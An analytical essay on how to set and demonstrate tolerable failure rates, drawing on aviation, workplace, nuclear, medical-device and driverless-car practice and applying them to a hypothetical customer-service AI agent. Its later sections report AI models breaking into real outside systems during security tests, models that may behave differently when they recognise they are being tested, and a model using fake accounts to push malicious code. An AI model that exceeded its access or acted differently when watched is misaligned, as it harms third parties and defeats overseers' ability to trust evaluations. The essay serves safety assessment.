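Aviation's best-known limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of these. A new aircraft should do better, so all its systems together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

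Checking that total meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the figure of a hundred conditions is an assumption. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each at the limit, its systems alone would cause as many severe accidents as all causes together did in the 1960s. The FAA writes that its figures do not represent accident-rate goals, and it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports the limit much better than the original arithmetic does.

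The limit applies to the average flight hour over the operating life of an aircraft type. "Catastrophic" means at least two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, so the same limit applies to a failure that kills two people and one that kills 400. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events it considers, and it doesn't think anyone can yet assign useful probabilities to crew errors.

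Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate such low failure rates from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent channels fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The calculation is invalid if one cause can disable both channels, so the FAA treats any failures that an applicant can't show to be independent as a single failure. It does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. A company that uses a second copy of a language model to check the first would have trouble meeting this rule, because both copies will tend to misread the same messages.

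Because data on component failure rates are imprecise, the FAA asks only that a calculated probability be "on the order of" the limit, which for catastrophic failures can mean up to three times higher. Applicants must still justify their assumptions and data. If they can't validate something critical, they must add a safety margin or show that the conclusion would hold anyway. Even a calculated probability below the limit is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

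### Software without a failure rate

These probabilities apply to parts that wear out or break. A software error is present from the start and causes a problem whenever an input triggers it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it lets applicants rely instead on "development assurance", working methodically enough to find and correct the errors. The work must be more rigorous when the possible effects are worse.

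For software, the FAA recognises a standard called DO-178, and the current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It sets five levels of rigour, each with a number of objectives for the developers to meet:

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
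| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

At the higher levels, developers trace requirements down to the code and back, and people who didn't write the code check much of the work. Level C tests must run every statement in the program. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. But DO-178C states that meeting a level does not imply any failure rate, and safety analysts may not use one in their calculations. An aircraft can therefore meet the limit of one in a billion without a failure rate for its software, which is its most complicated part.

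Aviation doesn't ask for a software failure probability, but it demands difficult evidence instead, which a language model can't supply. This makes aviation a weak precedent for AI developers who want to leave the probability out. Nobody wrote the model's weights or can trace any of them to a requirement such as "do not delete records the customer wants to keep". The model also runs almost the same code for every input, so a single prompt in a coverage test would exercise nearly every statement but show almost nothing about how the model behaves. The ordinary software around the agent, such as the code that checks confirmation codes, could still meet DO-178C's objectives.

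A failure rate is arguably more useful for a language model than for flight software. A company can give its agent thousands of realistic requests and count the mistakes, but flight software that failed once in a thousand ordinary inputs would never be released.

Even the most rigorous development can't make up for a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software was following its specification. Congress passed a law in response in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out one of the law's instructions by asking manufacturers to document more clearly the failure modes and how quickly pilots must respond.

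### British workplaces and the duty to go further

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them, is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and the HSE doesn't usually require further reduction. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

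The HSE based the limit for workers on the risk in the most dangerous occupations that British society seemed to tolerate, such as deep-sea fishing. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter because the public doesn't choose the risk or earn a wage from it. A risk of one in a million a year is tiny compared with the average person's total risk of death, roughly 1 in 100 a year. The upper limits seldom decide a case. British workers now face an average risk of death at work of around 1 in 250,000 a year, so the duty to reduce risk further is the real constraint for most employers.

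That duty predates the limits. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The HSE has no fixed formula for gross disproportion. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, its inspectors suggested that costs could exceed benefits by a factor of two where the risk to the public was low and ten where it was high. When evidence is limited, the HSE expects employers to err on the side of caution and start from established good practice.

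A few invented prices show how the test would apply to the customer-service agent. The agent's expected loss was 2,056 records a year, which at £50 a record is about £103,000 of harm. Having a person check every deletion request would take about 2,000 hours a year, which at £20 an hour would cost £40,000. If the check prevented all the harm, the company should introduce it. If it prevented only a fifth, the benefit would be about £21,000, and the check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Under the British test, the company would still have to introduce it unless it could show that paying about twice the benefit was grossly disproportionate.

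The United States may soon abandon a similar duty. Its radiation rules require operators to keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting that phrase and keeping the limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The agency found that the separate duty can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said designers of new reactors were trying to hit "a moving target", because people disagree about what is reasonable. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 17, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

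Nieh's complaint is fair, since a company under an open-ended duty can never be sure it has done enough. But a fixed limit gives a company no reason to adopt even a nearly free improvement once it meets that limit. This probably matters more for AI than for radiation shielding, because AI safeguards are changing quickly and a measure that was unaffordable last year may be cheap now.

### Accidents with many deaths

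A limit on individual risk treats one accident that kills 100 people like 100 accidents that kill one person each. The Netherlands, a crowded country with a large chemical industry, decided that this wasn't enough. Its guideline for hazardous sites allowed an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold:

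F(N) ≤ 10<sup>−3</sup> / N<sup>2</sup>

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths. A neutral line would fall only tenfold for each tenfold increase in N. The steeper slope was a policy choice. The Dutch government dealt with uncertainty mainly by prescribing one calculation method for everyone, which makes results comparable but not necessarily accurate. Local authorities could approve a site above the line if they gave reasons. Since January 2024, Dutch planning law has relied mostly on "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where authorities must consider how to protect people from fire, explosion or toxic gas.

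Other bodies have been much less averse to large accidents than the Dutch. The HSE's guideline is that an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch line at 50 deaths is once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter, although the HSE's figure is the most risk it would tolerate. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee suggested that regulators raise the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that an accident with 100 deaths would count as about 250. The final American policy has no such weighting.

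The main argument for extra aversion to large accidents is that the damage grows faster than the number of deaths. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and destroy trust in a whole industry. The NRC wrote in 1986 that severe accidents could erode public confidence in nuclear power even apart from their effects on health. Estimates for the largest accidents are also the least reliable, which is a reason to leave a wider safety margin for them.

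The argument against the Dutch test is that each victim's life matters equally, however many others die on the same day. Suppose one site would kill 1,000 people once in 500 million years, and another would kill 10 people once in 110,000 years. The first fails the test and the second passes, though the second has 45 times as many expected deaths. If a government spends its money on the first site instead of the second, more people will probably die. Setting a limit for each site also doesn't cap the national total, and an owner could meet the limit by splitting one site into two.

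I think some extra aversion is justified where a large accident does damage beyond the deaths it causes, but squaring the number of deaths seems hard to defend as a general rule. The choice of slope also matters for AI agents. The example company allows 36 wrongful deletions a year and one event of 10,000 or more records every five years. A neutral line starting from 36 events a year would allow an event that large only about once in 280 years. The company's second limit is therefore about 55 times looser than a neutral one, even though it looks like special protection against disasters. A line with the Dutch slope would require 2.8 million years between such events, and no company could show that its agent achieves that.

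### Standards that leave the limit to someone else

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, leaves the choice of tolerable risk to others and gives engineers a way to work out how reliable a safeguard must be to meet it. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. The standard has four "safety integrity levels", each ten times stricter than the one below. For safeguards that rarely have to act, level 1 means failing between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times they are needed, and level 4 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The valve's limit of 1 in 500 falls in level 2.

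IEC 61508 handles software much as aviation does, prescribing more rigorous methods at higher safety integrity levels. Its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

Working backwards from a tolerable rate is still useful for AI. If an agent attempts 100 wrongful deletions a month and the company using it will tolerate one, a separate safeguard has to stop 99% of them. Testing a safeguard for 99% reliability is much easier than showing directly that an agent fails only once in 10 million tasks. The calculation holds only if the safeguard doesn't fail on the same requests as the agent.

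Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They reduce the risks of a device, then judge each residual risk and the overall residual risk. A manufacturer can still accept a risk that misses its criteria if further reduction isn't practicable and the medical benefit outweighs the risk. This flexibility suits products as different as a thermometer and a heart valve, but it also lets a manufacturer choose criteria that its device already meets. For higher-risk devices, a regulator or an approved inspection body reviews the manufacturer's reasoning. An AI developer that sets its own criteria without such a reviewer has the same flexibility without the outside check on it.

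When a medical device manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, goes further. It requires manufacturers to assume that their software will fail when they classify it by how much harm it could do, and then to consider what outside the software would prevent an injury. The company could sensibly start the same way with the agent, by assuming that it will sooner or later order a disastrous deletion and asking what would prevent the permanent loss of the data. A 30-day hold on deleted records would be a good safeguard.

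### The competent human driver

Automated driving can be judged against human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

A comparison like this still needs a precise definition. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping contains a mathematical model of a competent driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking hard. If that driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too. This test works for a few well-defined situations but doesn't set an overall level of safety. The European Union's 2022 rules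 for fully automated vehicles therefore also suggest an overall figure, one death in 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing road vehicles. Authorities also audit the manufacturer, test the vehicle and require reports once it is in service.

With a human baseline, regulators don't have to argue about how many deaths are tolerable in the abstract, because society already tolerates the present number. But the baseline is only as good as current human performance, and few people would choose the American rate of about one road death per 80 million miles as a target if driving were invented today. A system can also match the human average while harming different people, for example by protecting its passengers better and cyclists worse.

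The obvious baseline for the agent is the clerks it replaces. The company could give both the same requests and compare how many records each wrongly deletes. But a clerk who misreads a message usually ruins one account, and one clerk's fatigue doesn't cause errors in other offices, whereas a flawed update to the agent affects every conversation at once. The agent might have a lower error rate than the clerks and still be far more likely to lose 20,000 records in an afternoon, so the company would have to compare the whole exceedance curve, not just the averages.

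### Choosing between limits, baselines and costs

An absolute limit is the easiest standard for an outsider to check, if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. A baseline requires less agreement about values, but there must be an existing way of doing the same job under the same conditions. A duty based on cost still applies after a company has met its limit, but it requires a price for the harm and an estimate of how much each measure would help.

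Most of these fields combine methods for setting tolerable risk. Britain sets upper limits and applies a cost test to risks below them. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also adopted the goal that the risks to society from nuclear power be comparable to or less than those of other ways of generating electricity. Each field relies most on the method for which it has evidence, and AI developers often lack that evidence.

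The 1960s regulators could start from millions of flight hours, and the FAA now has decades of service data on fairly stable designs. AI developers replace their models within months, so a good safety record may be for a model that is no longer in use. Aviation engineers can list the ways an aircraft can fail catastrophically, even if the figure of a hundred was a guess. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model that accepts any text and can use dozens of tools.

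The numerical limits for reactors and aircraft don't cover sabotage, which is handled by guards, fences and separate security rules. An AI developer can't exclude deliberate attacks as easily, because anyone who can message the agent can try to mislead it. The chance of failure depends partly on how hard people try, and it can rise overnight when somebody publishes a trick that works.

The harms are also less uniform. Most of these fields can count deaths, whereas a general-purpose model might give bad medical advice, leak private data or help someone write malicious software, and no common unit measures all three. The three methods are easier to apply to a single-purpose system. The customer-service company could use all of them today, because it can define a wrongful deletion, count its tasks, measure its clerks' performance and price a safeguard. The developer of the agent's underlying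 model could do the same for a few specific uses, but it doesn't know most of the ways its customers will use the model.

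## What failure rates testing and operating experience can support

The customer-service company has to show that the agent meets its limit, however it set that limit. The most direct evidence is a count of failures, first in tests and later in real use. Counting works well for common failures, but the testing it requires grows quickly as the tolerable rate falls.

### Tests that find no failures

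Suppose the company runs n test tasks and the agent deletes nothing it should have kept. If the true chance of a wrongful deletion is p per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

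p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 10,000. The agent handles ten million tasks a month, so these tests are still compatible with about 1,000 wrongful deletions a month. To show fewer than one a month on average, the company would need about 30 million clean tests, equal to three months of real traffic.

An agent whose true failure rate was exactly 1 in 10 million would get through 30 million tests without a failure only 5% of the time. To do so nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower. If the company fixes a failure, it has a new agent and should start counting again.

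The company can save a lot of effort by testing only the tasks where the failure can happen. Only one task in a thousand involves a deletion request, so 30,000 random tasks contain about 30 of them. If the company instead tests 30,000 deletion requests, about as many as the agent would receive in three months, and finds no wrongful deletions, the result supports a claim of fewer than one a month. This only works if the agent cannot delete anything during other tasks. Ordinary software around the agent could enforce that restriction, and engineers might even prove that it holds.

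The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that reviewers catch every wrongful deletion. If they catch only half, the bound doubles.

### The limits of testing for very reliable software

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody can test software long enough to show that it meets the failure rates such systems require. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

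Aircraft designers multiply the small failure probabilities of independent parts to estimate how often they will fail together. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying those rates gives a very low rate of joint failure, but the result is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli objected that programmers can make related mistakes, and that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

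Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long clean record should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s clean hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the customer-service company would have even odds of completing the next 30,000 tasks, about two hours of traffic, without one.

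Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including the developer's past record, a careful design process and formal proof. Such evidence can justify more confidence than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to use it to support a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. This helps explain why aviation standards do not require a software failure rate.

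A customer-service agent doesn't need to be nearly that reliable. Testing can just barely show that an agent makes no more than one wrongful deletion in 10 million tasks, but the same methods could never show that it deletes the whole database less than once in a thousand years. Estimating failures that rare requires a way to extrapolate beyond the sample.

### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. It started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could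 not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo has nearly driven the first of those distances. Its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. It takes the human rates from police reports, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table shows the approximate counts that follow from its figures, with 95% ranges that treat the human rate as exact:

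| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction in injuries is much larger than chance could explain. However, the ranges in the table leave out the uncertainty from crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is outside the range in the table. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate comes from several national sources, that its error is hard to calculate, and that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for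 serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its cars' advantage on those measures.

There is less evidence about the worst crashes. RAND's figure was for deaths, but Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries and contains only about three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only after it has the police report. If two more crashes were added, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%. RAND's 275-million-mile requirement also assumed no deaths, and a single death would have raised it to about 435 million miles.

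A large percentage reduction in a single city can rest on very little data. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The reduction in Los Angeles is also 100%, but it is much stronger evidence because human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes there.

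Some types of crash are still too rare to judge. Among crashes in which an airbag opened, Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions, against 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes, against 30 expected. Waymo does not count either difference as statistically significant, and nine head-on collisions are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 4 to 17. Waymo has plenty of evidence on collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 12 against 241 expected.

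Other research mostly agrees. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had already divided the crashes into eleven types after 56.7 million miles, though it too uses Waymo's data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares only the mix of crash types and uses no mileage, also finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share for driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both may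 be right.

Waymo obtained this evidence by carrying passengers, so it didn't have the evidence when it first removed the human driver. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that the first 7 million miles were too few to show any improvement in fatal crashes. A company that can't get such evidence before release has to rely partly on something other than test results.

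### Adding prior belief to test results

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a curve showing how plausible every possible failure rate is. Nobody can justify a particular curve for a new AI agent, and two reasonable curves can lead to very different conclusions.

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and other reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for cases where an expert can defend only one or two statements, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 million". Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion given the test results, and reports that conclusion.

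Suppose the company has that 80% confidence in its agent and wants to know whether the rate is below 1 in 10 million. That is one wrongful deletion a month, a stricter target than its limit of three. In the worst case consistent with its belief, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100 million, the highest value that counts as good. The other 20% sits just above 1 in 10 million, where the agent misses the target but is as likely as possible to pass the tests anyway. If c is the prior confidence, g the good rate and T the target, the confidence after n clean tests is

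c(1 − g)<sup>n</sup> / [c(1 − g)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − c)(1 − T)<sup>n</sup>]

Ten million clean tests raise the company's confidence from 80% to about 91%. To reach 95%, it needs 17 million:

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 million | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8 million |

The rule of three required 30 million clean tests, though its 95% is a confidence level rather than a degree of belief. A strong prior can therefore greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but a weak one does not reduce it at all. After only 30,000 clean tests, the company's degree of belief would rise from 80% to 80.04%, so a report that claimed 80% would rest almost entirely on the engineers' opinion.

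The prior belief must also concern a rate lower than the target. Suppose the company were 80% confident only that the rate was below the target itself, 1 in 10 million. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there would be an 80% chance that the rate was just below the target and a 20% chance that it was just above. Tests without failures would provide almost no evidence for one over the other, so confidence would stay at 80% however long testing went on.

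This method shows how much of a claim rests on judgement, but it is conservative only about what the expert leaves unspecified. If the engineers are 80% confident for bad reasons, the result will be too optimistic, and engineers who have just spent a year building an agent may judge it too favourably. The company could ask outsiders for the prior, or check how often the team's earlier predictions came true.

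### Testing against a failure rate set by an authority

Levy and Perl want a public authority to choose the tolerable failure probability, and they describe how a developer could test a system against it. The authority would publish the probability and the range of variations (in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise) over which the system has to meet it. The developer would sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on its failure probability. The system would receive a certificate only if the bound was no higher than the published figure. Outsiders could repeat the test without access to the model's weights, and the developer could not pick a limit to suit its results.

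RoMA is a sampling method that can test, for example, how reliably an emergency braking camera recognises pedestrians. It makes many slightly altered copies of one image and records, for each copy, the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and tries to transform them into one if they don't. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause an error. Because the scores measure how close the network came to each error, RoMA can estimate a failure rate even if none of the copies causes an error.

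An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pedestrian images and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a fixed minimum and maximum.

On small networks such as those for ACAS Xu, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method needed hours. That accuracy is enough for a tolerable failure rate of a few percent, but it is little evidence that the fitted curve is correct at a rate of one in a billion, the hourly figure that Levy and Perl use in their braking example.

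Hoeffding's inequality is an even bigger obstacle at such rates. Levy and Perl acknowledge that its margins are conservative, and they count it as an advantage that a developer can work out the sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the sample size is

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>

A computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 73 years. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion images with no failures. The example also compares a limit per hour with a result per image, so one would have to be converted. Levy and Perl present it as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

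When researchers replaced random characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, language models' scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close to the truth, for example 94.44% against 94.61%, but the method no longer guaranteed them. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is about 17,000 times the customer-service agent's estimated failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

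Levy and Perl suggest that a developer in this position could test a different kind of variation, such as substituting words with similar meanings, for which the scores usually do follow a normal distribution. But the certificate would then no longer cover typing errors, which customers will keep making.

gRoMA also treats every variation as random. Its developers deliberately exclude attacks, following aviation's approach to component failure, which suits a sensor on a car better than an agent that anyone can message. The method starts from inputs the system already handles correctly, so it measures how stable the correct answers are and leaves out requests the agent misreads from the start.

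Most of these problems come from the statistics, which the division of labour doesn't depend on. An authority could publish a failure rate and a set of conditions, and a developer could test against them with the simple counting methods described above.

### A real count: break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were instructed to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs.

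The observed rate is about one incident per 47,000 runs. With only three incidents, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. Counting the six runs instead of the three incidents gives 1 in 23,500, but four of those runs repeated the same test against the same organisation. They are not independent, so an interval based on six would be too narrow.

It is less clear how many of the 141,006 runs had internet access. Anthropic describes them as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on a later company document, treats them all as runs with open internet access, which goes further than Anthropic's description. If only a tenth of them had a working connection, the rate among those runs would be ten times higher.

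In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. Its first search had missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. So it would be wrong to divide four by 141,006. The figure of 1 in 47,000 describes only the first, incomplete review.

After this, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases that were at least as severe. Four incidents in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. This second rate is close to meaningless as a measure of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because in many of these records the model had no internet connection or no reason to attack anything. A company could quote it to look safe without stating anything false.

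None of these rates applies to ordinary customers, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The useful rate would be break-ins per run that had a working connection and a similar task, but nobody has published the number of such runs.

### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that future tasks will be like the tests. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists reasons why this assumption often fails after release: the data change, users adapt to the system, and people find uses that nobody planned for. The customer-service company might add a cheaper subscription and receive thousands of messages asking to "drop" the old one. If its tests contained no such messages, they provide no bound on how often the agent will take "drop" to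 mean "delete".

Attackers pose a harder problem, because they can deliberately repeat an input that would occur by chance only once in 10 million messages. An agent could pass 30 million tests on ordinary customers' messages and still be one that any determined person can fool in an afternoon. The company could hire people to attack the agent and report how much effort they needed, but that effort can't be converted into a failure rate per task.

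All copies of the agent also share the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. When 1,000 copies each handle 30 requests, the company learns about one model, whereas it would learn about 1,000 people if 1,000 clerks did the same work. Test writers make this worse by generating large test sets from a few patterns. If the company produced 30 million tests by changing the names and dates in 3,000 basic requests, it has tested only 3,000 cases for any failure that depends on the type of request, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 types of request.

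Trying each request only once can also miss weaknesses. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's formatting made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. Suppose the agent mishandles one request in ten, but only on a fifth of attempts. Trying every request once would give an error rate of 2% and miss four-fifths of the requests it can mishandle, whereas ten independent tries of each would find about 89% of them. The company should therefore run each test request many times, in several wordings, and record both the average error rate and how many requests ever go wrong. It still needs new requests, because a thousand runs of one message show only how reliably the agent handles that message.

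A more troubling possibility is that the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Thirty million clean tests would then count as only 3 million, and the bound would rise from one wrongful deletion a month to ten. If it recognised every test, the results would contain no information about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

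Whether the most capable models behave differently when they recognise a test is still disputed. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users' work. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later examined a test in which another model, Claude Mythos 5, targeted a real software developer. They agreed that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether better training or recognition of the test explained the improvement.

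Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built simulated versions of the situations behind its break-ins. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. In the real incidents, some models had also decided that they were in a simulation, but wrongly. A test may therefore overstate the danger if a model behaves recklessly because it recognises the test, or understate it if recognising the test makes the model behave better. Anthropic cautions against reading the percentages as rates for real use, since the simulations were designed to provoke harm. It also reports that its testing before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

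For the customer-service agent, the company can reduce the problem fairly easily by replaying real messages from past customers, with personal details replaced by realistic ones, against a copy of its database. The agent would then have little to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This is much harder for tests of dangerous behaviour, because the developer can't let the model act on real targets.

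### Updating the bound after release

Once the agent is in use, every task adds evidence. If the company counts k wrongful deletions, the rule of three becomes a slightly longer rule. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the number below divided by the number of tasks:

| Wrongful deletions counted | Divide this by the number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10.5 |

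One month of ten million tasks without a wrongful deletion gives an upper bound of three deletions a month, which is the company's limit. A month with one deletion gives a bound of 4.7, so the company could not yet show that it meets the limit, even though it expected one deletion a month. Three deletions in three months give a bound of 2.6 a month, so a longer record can include some failures and still support the claim.

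Customers bear the risk while this evidence accumulates, so the company should start small. Suppose it has 30,000 clean tests and sends the agent 1% of its traffic in the first month. At the bound of 1 in 10,000, it should expect up to ten wrongful deletions. If there are none, the bound falls to 1 in 43,000, and at 10% of traffic in the second month it should expect up to 23. After another clean month the bound is 1 in 377,000, and a month of full traffic should produce at most about 27. Launching at full scale right after the tests could have meant 1,000 wrongful deletions in the first month. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Bishop and colleagues call this gradual approach "confidence bootstrapping" and use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each step.

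Operating data undercount recent failures, because a customer may not discover a missing record until the next tax return. The company could check a random sample of deletions by hand instead of waiting for complaints. It also shouldn't recalculate an ordinary 95% bound every day and announce the result on the first day it looks good, because with enough attempts one result will eventually look good by chance. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe newer methods whose bounds stay valid however often someone checks them. One of these combines a few human-checked results with many machine-generated ones, and raises an alarm when the running risk has clearly increased.

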